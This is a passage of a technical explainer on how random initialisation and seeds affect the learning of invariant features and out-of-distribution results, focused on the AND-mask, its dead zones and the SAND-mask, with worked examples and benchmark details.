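# How parameter initialisation affects the learning of invariant features, and the spread of results on out-of-distribution data

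## Background: invariant features, starting weights and random seeds

Two runs of the same training code on the same data can produce neural networks that score alike on familiar data but very differently on data from a new source. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. The starting values are the network's initialisation, and they usually come from a random number generator, or otherwise from earlier training. Initialisation matters especially in methods that try to make networks robust to new data, because several of these methods create regions of parameter space where learning stops. A run that begins in the wrong place may never reach the solution the method was designed to find.

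In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on statements about the geometry of cities. The runs differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, and their final training losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then trained each network further on a new task, computing angles between cities that all came from one of two groups. On questions that mixed the groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Networks that failed on these questions had fitted the familiar ones as well as the networks that succeeded.

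### Environments and the features that hold across them

A network can do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere if it relies on a spurious feature, which is a property that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes in other data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, which is a spurious feature. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, since its relation to the label is the same everywhere.

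Several data sets give a better basis for telling the two apart than one does. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90% in photographs from another. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but it varies, which suggests that grass is not an invariant feature. Each source of data with its own distribution is called an environment. Different hospitals, camera locations or years can be different environments. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a distribution other than that of the training data, for instance from an environment not included in training.

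Ordinary training makes no use of the boundaries between environments. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the examples and minimises the average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. In the notation of Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, environment $e$ supplies $n_e$ examples $(x_i^e, y_i^e)$, and a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ has the losses

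$$L_e(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big),\qquad L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}L_e(\theta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments, and $L$ is the pooled loss. If all environments are the same size, $L$ is exactly the average over all examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps,

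$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^{k}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{k}).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. Because $\nabla L$ is the mean of the environments' gradients $\nabla L_e$, a parameter can change even when the change lowers the loss in one environment and raises it in another. Later methods use gradient masks to block such changes.

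A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how pooling data from different environments can produce a rule that fails in a new one. A variable $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and a second variable $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in both environments. A prediction from both variables has the weights $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, or about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Nearly all the weight falls on $X_2$, an effect of the label, because it tracks $Y$ with less noise than $X_1$ does. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the rule fitted to pooled data gives predictions that are far too large, while the rule that uses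 only $X_1$ works as before. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore aim for a low loss in the worst of all the environments that could arise, including those absent from training.

### What a seed can change

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. The code determines which choices the seed fixes, so "five seeds" can mean different things in different papers.

The seed sets the initial weights and may also set the order of the training examples, which determines the contents of each batch. Some programs also use it for dropout (switching off random units during training), for splitting the data into training and validation parts, or for sampling hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) typically keeps the data split fixed and varies the initial weights and the batch order. *In Search of Lost Domain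 Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) redraws everything, including hyperparameters and splits. The spread between runs that differ only in their seed, here called seed spread, therefore includes more sources of variation in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* than in *WILDS*.

A seed sometimes controls fewer sources of randomness than its users intended. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used code that applied the seed to the weights and dropout but not to data shuffling. All three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats its reported spread as a lower bound, which is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed with only three runs.

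Separating the sources of randomness requires a different seed for each. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did this for language models, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same kind of overlap in image generators, where it also varied the noise that training adds to images. So it makes little sense to attribute a certain percentage of the spread to the initial weights and the rest to the data order.

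Yang and Park crossed the initial weights and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other initial weights. In that experiment, a good result depended on the particular pairing of weights and data order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the two separately and found that each changed OOD accuracy without changing accuracy on familiar data.

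Even with every seed fixed, two training runs can produce different networks. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding errors. In *The FID Lottery*, 24 training runs with the same seed ended with weights that typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size.

### How the start can decide between solutions

Often, many different solutions achieve low training loss. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations.

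Suppose an invariant input $x_1$ and a spurious input $x_2$ are equal in every training example, and the label equals them both. The model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ fits perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$, so the training loss is the same for a model that uses only the invariant input, $(1, 0)$, and one that uses only the spurious input, $(0, 1)$. Since the two inputs are identical in training, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. A run from $(0, 0)$ therefore ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, one from $(0.5, -0.5)$ ends at $(1, 0)$, and one from $(-0.5, 0.5)$ ends at $(0, 1)$. On test data where $x_2$ has the opposite sign, the first model always outputs zero, the second is always right, and the third gives the right number with the wrong sign.

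In a neural network, the equally good solutions may also lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter example that has minima at $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$. Both have zero pooled loss, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. Only the separate losses of the two training observations distinguish them. The first minimum is present in both losses, while the second appears only after averaging, and no run from the same starting points would find it by training on either observation alone. Parascandolo and colleagues regard such a minimum as a patchwork of unrelated tricks, unlikely to work in a new environment.

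The starting weights can also matter when no solutions are tied. If a method's updates are zero throughout part of the parameter space, a run that starts there stays there, even if there are much better solutions elsewhere.

### The test tasks

Four test beds recur in this literature. Two of them, ColoredMNIST and Spirals, are artificial, and their designers know which feature is invariant because they put it there.

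Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, and then a random 25% of the labels are flipped. A rule that uses only the digit can therefore reach 75% accuracy in every environment. Each image is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A rule that uses only the colour averages 85% accuracy in training but gets 10% in the test.

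*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces ColoredMNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. When the two disagree, the colour predicts the label better in both training environments, so the most accurate training rule ignores the digit. The two features therefore don't fit the training data equally well, and minimising training error works against test accuracy. The construction also favours any method that looks for the second-easiest feature. For this reason, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, added a reversed version in which the digit is more predictive than the colour.

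In Spirals, a task designed by Parascandolo and colleagues, each example has 34 input numbers. Two of them place a point on one of two interlocking spirals, and which spiral it is gives the label in every environment. The other 32 hold a shortcut. Each environment has its own random vector, which supplies these numbers for one class and, with its sign reversed, for the other. With the usual 32 training environments, a single linear rule on the shortcut numbers can classify all the training data perfectly, whereas separating the spirals takes a strongly curved boundary that a network learns slowly. In the test data the shortcut numbers are random for each example, so a network that relies on them scores at chance. Parascandolo and colleagues reran their best settings with 50 seeds, and Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) later used 20 seeds in their tests on the task in *SAND-mask*.

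Camelyon17 consists of real medical images. The WILDS version holds 455,954 patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, cut from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue, as it does in half the patches in each part of the data. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches and 33,560 patches for validation on familiar data. A fourth supplies 34,904 patches for OOD validation, and the fifth supplies the 85,054 test patches. The hospitals' images differ mainly because each hospital stains tissue differently. The designers chose the fifth hospital for testing because its images looked the most distinctive.

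Two aspects of this design affect how to read a Camelyon17 score. The validation patches for familiar data come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they closely resemble them. There is also only one test hospital, so repeated runs measure the variation between networks but not between hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a recent use of the task, keeps the same division of patches but merges the two held-out hospitals into one target, so its accuracy on that target is not comparable with the usual test score.

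DomainBed, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is a suite for comparing methods under common rules. Its first release had seven image data sets, including ColoredMNIST, and nine training methods. For each data set, DomainBed holds out one environment, trains on the others, and repeats this for every environment. Its average over ColoredMNIST therefore combines the original hard case, in which the reversed environment is held out, with two cases in which the network trains on that environment.

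The suite also fixes rules for model selection, the choice of which hyperparameters or checkpoint to report. For each method and hidden environment it tries 20 random hyperparameter settings and picks one by one of three rules:

- The first rule takes the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- The second leaves out each training environment in turn and takes the settings with the best average on the one left out.
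- The third, the oracle, looks at validation data from the test environment itself, with one look per setting and only at the end of training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject the oracle as a benchmarking method because a real user would have no data from the test domain. WILDS uses an intermediate method for Camelyon17, selecting models on the fourth hospital and testing them on the fifth.

### Standard deviation and standard error

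Papers usually report a mean over runs with a second number behind it, and that number can be either of two things. For $n$ runs with accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and mean $\bar a$, the standard deviation and the standard error of the mean are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard deviation measures how much results vary between runs. The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate their mean, and it shrinks as runs are added even if the standard deviation stays the same. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is 1.9 points for ten runs and 0.6 for a hundred. Someone who will train and use a single network needs the standard deviation, while someone comparing the average results of two methods needs the standard error.

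WILDS reports standard deviations, usually over three runs but over ten for Camelyon17, because results on that dataset vary so much. DomainBed reports standard errors over three repetitions of the whole study. Multiplying these by $\sqrt{3}$ gives standard deviations, but they are still not comparable with those in WILDS, because each repetition contributes the model selected from a search over 20 candidates, and the results of selected models may vary more or less than those of single runs.

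An outlier solution is a run whose OOD behaviour is far from that of most runs of the same procedure. It cannot be detected from the mean, standard deviation and standard error alone. Suppose nine runs score 70% and one scores 20%. The mean is 65%, the standard deviation is 15.8 points and the standard error is 5 points. Five runs at 50% and five at 80% give the same three figures, but contain no outlier.

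## How requiring gradients to agree creates regions where learning stops

Ordinary training averages the gradients of all environments and moves every parameter along the average. In 2020 Parascandolo and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, the AND-mask, which computes the same average but moves a parameter only if enough of the environments' gradients for that parameter have the same sign. Otherwise, the parameter keeps its current value. Early in training, that value is still close to its random initial value, so the rule can leave traces of the random initialisation in the trained network.

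### Why averaging can favour shortcuts

Training computes the gradient for each example separately, as if that example were the whole data set, so any pattern that fits the example looks relevant. Whether the pattern recurs in other examples can therefore affect the update only when training combines the gradients.

Averaging gradients across training environments acts like a logical OR, because the average is large if any one gradient is large enough. Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the effect with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, a previous owner has drawn red arrows over the solutions, and in the other someone has written the answers by hand. A reader can solve every puzzle by following the arrows or reading the notes, but will then fail on a third book that has neither. Each trick works in only one book, but pooling the books rewards both. The problem is worse because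 shortcuts are usually quick to learn, so gradient descent uses them to reduce the pooled loss. Once the loss is low, little gradient remains to drive the slower learning of the invariant feature.

A geometric mean behaves more like a logical AND than an arithmetic mean does, because a product is large only if no factor is close to zero. If a parameter's gradients in two environments are 4 and 0.01, their arithmetic mean is about 2 and their geometric mean is 0.2. Parascandolo and colleagues show that when the environments have simple bowl-shaped losses that share a minimum, following the geometric mean slows progress in directions where those losses curve differently.

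The geometric mean is awkward in practice, though. It is undefined when the gradients' signs differ, a single zero gradient stops the parameter from updating, and computing it stably requires logarithms. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, would also undo most of the change in magnitude. The zeros would survive this rescaling, so the AND-mask keeps them and uses the ordinary average for everything else.

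### The AND-mask step by step

With $d$ environments, one training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla L_e$ of the loss in each environment $e$.
2. For each parameter $j$, replace the $d$ gradient components by their signs, $+1$, $-1$ or 0, and add them up.
3. Set the mask to $m_j=1$ if $\tau d\le\big|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}([\nabla L_e]_j)\big|$, and to $m_j=0$ otherwise.
4. Multiply the averaged gradient by the mask, component by component, and take the step $\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\eta\,m\odot\nabla L(\theta^k)$.

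The agreement threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. If no sign is zero, a gradient component passes when it has the same sign in at least $d(1+\tau)/2$ of the $d$ environments. With 16 environments, a component with 13 positive signs and 3 negative ones passes at $\tau=0.5$, which requires 12 matching signs, but fails at $\tau=0.7$, which requires 14. Every component passes at $\tau=0$, so the method is the same as ordinary training, while $\tau=1$ requires all the signs to match.

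The mask does not depend on the size of the gradients. Gradient components of 5 and 0.01 from two environments both pass, and the first environment determines nearly all of the step. Components of $-5$, $-5$ and $0.0001$ fail at $\tau=1$, although the third environment's loss hardly depends on the parameter. Shahtalebi and colleagues criticise the mask for this, since a tiny gradient, whose sign may be mostly noise, can switch an update on or off.

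### Scoring the consistency of a solution

The mask is a cheap stand-in for a more exact idea of what makes a solution invariant. Suppose training ends at $\theta^*$. Starting there, move through parameter space in any direction, as long as the loss in environment $e$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its value at $\theta^*$. Call the connected region covered in this way $N^{\epsilon}_{e,\theta^*}$. Judged by environment $e$ alone, every point in it is about as good as $\theta^*$. Parascandolo and colleagues define the inconsistency of $\theta^*$ as the largest gap between two environments' losses anywhere in such a region:

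$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{(e,e')}\ \max_{\theta\in N^{\epsilon}_{e,\theta^*}}\big|L_{e'}(\theta)-L_{e}(\theta)\big|.$$

One example is a network with two hidden units that fits a staircase rising from 0 to 1 and then to 2. Environment A contains the inputs below 0.5 and environment B contains the rest. One unit produces the first stair and the other produces the second, so the network combines two local solutions. Changing the second unit's output weight from 1 to $-0.5$ leaves the loss in A almost unchanged but ruins the fit in B, so the inconsistency is large.

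For a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that starts from weights $\theta^0$ drawn from a distribution $p$, the invariant learning consistency is the negative of the average inconsistency of its end points:

$$\mathrm{ILC}(\mathcal{A},p)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta^0\sim p}\big[\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\mathcal{A}_\infty(\theta^0))\big].$$

The score's definition includes the distribution of initial parameters, so the same algorithm can score differently under two initialisation schemes. But because the score is an expectation, it can hide rare bad runs. If 99 starts in 100 lead to an inconsistency of 0.1 and the last leads to 10, the average is 0.199, the same as for an algorithm whose every run has an inconsistency of 0.199.

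### Where the dead zones come from

For one parameter and $d$ environments, the gradient signs can form $2^d$ patterns of plus and minus. At $\tau=1$, only two of these pass the AND-mask, all plus and all minus. Shahtalebi and colleagues used this count to argue that the AND-mask creates "dead zones", where the masked gradient vanishes although the loss is still far from a minimum.

If every sign were the result of a fair coin flip, the probability that a component passes at a threshold above zero would be

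$$P(m_j=1)=2^{\,1-d}\sum_{k\ge d(1+\tau)/2}^{d}\binom{d}{k}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the mask would then block 50% of components with two environments, 75% with three and 99.997% with 16. The last column of the table replaces the fair coin with a more realistic case, in which each environment's sign matches a common underlying direction 90% of the time.

| Environments | Random signs, $\tau=1$ | Random signs, $\tau=0.5$ | 90% reliable signs, $\tau=1$ |
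|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% pass | 50% pass | 82% pass |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.00000005% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

With two or three environments, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 changes nothing, because the sum of the signs can take only a few values. Unanimity is hard to reach with many environments, even when each sign is fairly reliable.

Parascandolo and colleagues present the blocking of gradients with random signs as a strength. For $d$ sets of independent Gaussian gradients over $n$ parameters, they prove that the expected squared length of the averaged gradient is proportional to $n/d$, while that of the masked gradient shrinks exponentially in $d$. In a simulation with 3,000 parameters and a required agreement of 80%, the masked gradient was zero whenever there were more than 100 sets of gradients. A zero gradient prevents a pattern that nothing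 else in the data supports from influencing the weights, but it also leaves the weights at their initial values.

A single parameter $\theta$ is enough to see what this does to a training run. Let the losses in two environments be $L_A=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_B=\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. Their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $\theta-3$, and the averaged gradient is $\theta-2$. Plain descent therefore ends at 2 from every start. Masked descent at $\tau=1$ depends on where it begins:

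- Below 1, both gradients are negative, so $\theta$ rises. As it passes 1 the gradient in A changes sign and the mask closes. With small steps and no momentum, the run ends at 1.
- Above 3, both gradients are positive, so $\theta$ falls until it reaches 3 and stops there.
- Between 1 and 3 the signs differ, and $\theta$ never moves.

Suppose the starts are uniform on $[0,5]$. A fifth of the runs end at 1, two fifths end at 3, and the other two fifths stay spread evenly between 1 and 3. The final values have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.83, whereas under plain descent the standard deviation is zero. The masked runs also differ in how well they fit, because the pooled loss is 0.5 at the point where plain descent ends and 1 at either edge of the dead zone.

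With more environments of this shape, the dead zone at $\tau=1$ runs from the lowest of their minima to the highest. If 16 environments have minima drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the zone's average width is about 3.5. At $\tau=0.5$, the zone runs from the fifth-lowest minimum to the fifth-highest, and its average width is about 1.1. Lowering the threshold narrows the range of points where training can end, but also allows updates that raise the loss in up to a quarter of the environments.

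### Why the convergence guarantee does not help

Parascandolo and colleagues prove that masked descent converges in a certain sense. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the gradient of the pooled loss changes no faster than at rate $C$ and that the learning rate is at most $1/C$. Each masked step then lowers the pooled loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|m\odot\nabla L\|^2$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of all these decreases is at most the starting loss $L(\theta^0)$, and after $k$ steps the run must have visited a point where

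$$\|m\odot\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\le\frac{2L(\theta^0)}{\eta k}.$$

For ordinary descent, where $m=1$ everywhere, this means the run comes close to a point where the pooled loss is flat. With the mask, the left side can also be zero where the pooled loss is not flat, because the mask itself can be zero. A run that starts at $\theta=2.9$ in the two-parabola example has an averaged gradient of 0.9, a mask of 0 and therefore a masked gradient of 0, so it never moves and satisfies the bound from the start. The proposition rules out divergence and shows that small full-batch steps never raise the pooled loss, but it places no limit on the loss at which a run gets stuck.

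### Why real gradients are not coin flips

If gradient signs were random, the AND-mask could not train a network. The network that worked best on Spirals had about 140,000 parameters, 32 environments and a threshold of 1. With random signs, only one gradient component would pass the mask about every 15,000 steps. The network learned the spirals, so its gradients must have agreed far more often than that.

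Gradients can agree across environments because the environments share structure. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2025) describes each input as a mixture of class-specific and environment-specific parts. If a network's output depends only on the class-specific part, the expected loss and its gradient are the same in every environment. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) shows in a lemma that if the gradient of a single example is a true value plus symmetric noise, its sign matches the true sign more than half the time. But a probability only slightly above half helps little at $\tau=1$, which requires every sign to agree. If each of 16 signs is independently right 60% of the time, all of them agree in about 0.03% of cases.

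Measurements on images support the idea of partial agreement. In *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery*, Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2021) compared the gradients of pairs of images during ordinary training. In all three image collections, two images from the same environment had more similar gradients than two from different environments. Both images in a pair belonged to the same class, so differences between classes could not explain the gap.

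Agreement in sign is a weaker condition than invariance, as ColoredMNIST shows. In a logistic model with a single weight on colour, the best weight is $\ln 4\approx1.39$ in the training environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and $\ln 9\approx2.20$ in the one where it matches 90% of the time. If the weight starts at zero, both gradients push it up, so the mask lets the updates through until the weight reaches 1.39. The model then relies on colour almost as heavily as it would after ordinary training, and does just as badly on the test.

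Treating each image as a separate environment does not solve this. Parascandolo and colleagues favour this stricter reading, arguing that a feature present in only 80% of cow pictures cannot be the cow. But with the flipped labels in ColoredMNIST, the per-image gradient signs for a linear model's colour weight sum to about 70% of the number of images, while those for a digit weight sum to about 50%. Any threshold high enough to block the colour therefore also blocks the digit. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may start to discard the features of cows if some pictures labelled as cows contain no cow.

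### How a parameter can leave a dead zone

The two-parabola runs get stuck so completely because they use exact gradients, no momentum and one parameter. Practical training relaxes all three conditions.

Many optimisers use momentum, which adds to each step a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. When the mask sets a parameter's gradient to zero, a parameter whose last step was $s$ continues by $\beta s$, then $\beta^2 s$, and so on, a total of $s\beta/(1-\beta)$. With the common value $\beta=0.9$, it moves a further nine times its last step. Shahtalebi and colleagues name momentum as the way for the AND-mask to get out of a dead zone. How far momentum carries a parameter depends on the learning rate. In the two-parabola example, a run that starts at 0 ends at about 2.1 with a learning rate of 0.01 and at about 1.1 with a rate of 0.001. A run that starts between 1 and 3 has no previous step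 to continue, so momentum cannot move it.

Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients, and after several thousand masked steps that estimate is close to zero. With Adam's usual settings, the first gradient to pass the mask then produces a step of about three times the learning rate, however small the gradient is. In the notes to their code, Parascandolo and colleagues warn that Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent can behave quite differently under the mask, and suggest trying both.

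Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The released code applies the decay after the mask by default, so masked weights shrink too. In the two-parabola example, weak decay pulls every run that starts above 1 down to about 1, where the two gradients begin to counteract the decay, so the spread between starts disappears. If the environments' minima had been at $-1$ and $1$, decay would have taken the weight to zero, which is a good value for a weight on a shortcut.

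This can take a long time. When each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, shrinking it from 3 to 1 takes $\ln 3/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$, that is 1.1 million steps with a decay strength of $\lambda=0.0001$ and about 2,200 with $\lambda=0.05$. The code notes recommend searching decay strengths up to 1, potentially much higher than usual. Decay can also act faster if the decay term is part of the gradient given to Adam, which scales up the small but steady gradient of an otherwise frozen weight.

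The sign of one parameter's gradient depends on the values of the others. Suppose the minimum in environment A lies at $1+\phi$ instead of 1, where $\phi$ is a second parameter that starts at 0 and rises because its gradients in both environments are negative. A run with $\theta=2$ is stuck at first. Once $\phi$ exceeds 1, the minimum in A lies above 2, both gradients for $\theta$ are negative, and $\theta$ starts to rise. A network has many such dependencies, so a parameter that is stuck at the start may move later, and may then get stuck again.

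**Batch noise.** Gradients estimated from random batches sometimes agree in sign by chance. At $\theta=1.2$ the exact gradients in the example are 0.2 and $-1.8$. If batch noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each, both estimates are negative in 41% of steps and both positive in 2%, so the parameter drifts upwards, towards the minimum of the pooled loss. Noise therefore allows some movement in the dead zone, but only by letting through updates that the mask was meant to block.

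Rescaling, another common adjustment, does not free a stuck parameter, because a gradient component of zero stays at zero when multiplied. Masking removes so much of the gradient that Parascandolo and colleagues often multiply what remains in each layer by the ratio of all components to unmasked ones. If 1% of the components pass the mask, they become 100 times larger.

### The original experiments

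On Spirals, Parascandolo and colleagues compared the AND-mask with networks regularised by dropout, batch normalisation, and L1 or L2 penalties, which push weights towards zero. They also tried two methods that use environment labels. One trains the network to hide which environment an input came from, and the other is the penalty method of Arjovsky and colleagues. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. Its best settings were a threshold of 1, three hidden layers of 256 units, Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and an L2 coefficient of 0.0001. Without the mask, the best of five runs first switched from the shortcuts to the spirals at 1,024 environments.

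The most robust results came from combining the mask with L1 or L2 regularisation. Parascandolo and colleagues attribute this to neurons that happen to be tuned to the shortcuts at initialisation, which regularisation helps suppress. This explanation fits how a dead zone behaves. Gradients for weights on the shortcut inputs conflict between environments, so the mask blocks them. This stops the network from learning the shortcut but leaves any response to it already present in the random weights, and the L1 or L2 penalty suppresses that response.

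The mask got some help from the test data during the hyperparameter search, because the researchers saved computing time by stopping any trial with training accuracy above 97% and test accuracy below 60%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that masked training can find the spirals, but weaker evidence that someone without OOD data would choose the right settings.

They also measured which gradient components the mask keeps at the start of training. In ten randomly initialised networks with 16 environments, they shuffled either the spiral inputs or the shortcut inputs between examples, so that only the unshuffled inputs carried information about the label. Without a mask, the ordinary averaged gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the gradient due to the spirals, and the shortcuts dominated. With $\tau$ near 1, most of the components that survived the mask carried signal from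 the spirals. This is direct evidence that the mask can separate the features before any learning, at least on a task whose shortcuts differ completely between environments.

A second set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and treated each image in a batch of 80 as its own environment. With randomly assigned labels, an ordinary network memorised the training set, but raising the mask's threshold slightly was enough to prevent this. With the correct labels, networks learned and generalised both with and without the mask. Each setting was run with two seeds. When only 25% of the labels were shuffled, the best threshold was 0.2, which about 9% of gradient components would pass if their signs were random. The masked network's test accuracy rose slowly and steadily, while the ordinary network's peaked early and then fell as it memorised the wrong labels.

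The last test was imitation of a skilled player in CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The training data came from 64 levels and the test data from 2,000. Parascandolo and colleagues applied the mask over time. Each batch came from one level, and the gradient updated a parameter only if a running average of its gradient signs was far enough from zero. They multiplied the accumulated momentum by the mask, so that past momentum could not keep changing a blocked parameter. Weight decay after the mask improved performance, and it improved the ordinary baseline too. The ten best of 1,024 trials with the mask had lower test losses than the ten best of 1,024 without it. The five best masked trials used thresholds between 0.36 and 0.47, well below the full agreement that worked on Spirals. Because these results compare only the best trials, they give little evidence about how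 the mask affects runs with an unlucky initialisation.

### Sign agreement from a pretrained start

Mansilla and colleagues tested a nearly identical rule on real images. Their Agr-Sum method adds up the environments' gradients for components where all signs agree and sets the other components to zero. They warned that this may leave "dead weights" that never change, so they designed a second method, Agr-Rand, that gives conflicting components a small random value instead. If stuck weights were a serious obstacle in this setting, the noise should have helped.

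Agr-Sum and Agr-Rand both raised average accuracy on PACS and Office-Home, but neither did on VLCS, which consists entirely of photographs. Each result is an average over 20 runs for every held-out environment, with three environments for training. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 63.9%, Agr-Sum 65.8% and Agr-Rand 65.3%. On Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in four visual styles, the averages were 44.7%, 46.1% and 46.0%. A control experiment drew all three gradients from a single environment, and in three of the four PACS tests this did worse than drawing them from different environments. The gain therefore came at least partly from agreement across environments and not just from smaller updates.

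The mask also did not widen the spread between runs. On PACS, the standard deviation was lower under Agr-Sum than under ordinary training for three of the four held-out environments, and almost the same for the fourth. This is probably due in large part to the starting point, as every run began with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and only the size of the final layer had to change. A weight that stays unchanged in such a network keeps a useful value instead of the random one it would have in a randomly initialised network. With only three training environments, a quarter of the gradient components would pass the mask even if their signs were random.

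*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies a gradient mask to a language model, again starting from pretrained weights. The model was trained on groups of problems that share a logical structure but are set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. Each component of the averaged gradient is multiplied by $\exp(-sV)$, where $V$ is the variance of that component across the four subjects and $s=0.5$. Replacing this smooth factor with the AND-mask lowered OOD accuracy by 2.1 points on each of three reasoning benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss to the AND-mask making updates too sparse early in training. The main comparison used three seeds, but the paper reports no measure of spread for the comparison of masks.

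A smooth factor never reaches zero, but that doesn't guarantee progress. In the two-parabola example, the variance of the gradients is 1 everywhere, so the factor multiplies every step by 0.61. This removes the dead zone, but all runs end at 2, the same solution as ordinary training. If the minima were at 1 and 11, the variance would be 25 and the factor about 0.000004 everywhere, even far outside the two minima, where both gradients have the same sign. Plain gradient descent at an ordinary learning rate would then barely move from any starting point.

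## What the starting point did to masked training, and whether a smoother mask helped

In 2021 Shahtalebi and colleagues argued that dead zones make the outcome of masked training depend on where it starts. A run whose parameters begin in or near a dead zone can reach fewer solutions. Some such runs end in outlier solutions, which nobody can recognise without OOD test data. The researchers tested the idea on Spirals and proposed a smoother mask, the SAND-mask, as a remedy.

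In the two-parabola example, plain descent ends at 2 from every start, while masked runs without momentum end anywhere between 1 and 3. Masked training therefore has more end points over all starts. The pool shrinks only in the sense that a single run's start limits where it can end. For example, a masked run that starts at 2.4 can only end at 2.4.

Some kinds of failure are visible in the training loss, but others may only show up on OOD data. In the parabola example, a run stuck at 2.9 has a pooled loss of 0.9, compared with 0.5 at the best point. On Spirals, the training loss may not distinguish a network that relies on the shortcut from one that has learned the spirals, because the shortcut alone classifies all the training data perfectly. Telling them apart then requires data with different shortcuts.

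Such data need not come from the test environment, since a researcher can hold out one of the training environments instead. DomainBed's second selection rule does this, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then use the best settings to retrain the network on all the training environments. The retrained network starts from a new, untested initialisation, so for a method whose results depend on initialisation, the rule can validate the settings but not the final network.

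### What an initialisation test can isolate

Shahtalebi and colleagues ran their Spirals tests with 20 seeds and varied the momentum, the noise and the initialisation. Momentum can carry a moving parameter through a dead zone, noise can make gradients agree there by chance, and the initialisation determines whether the parameter starts inside one.

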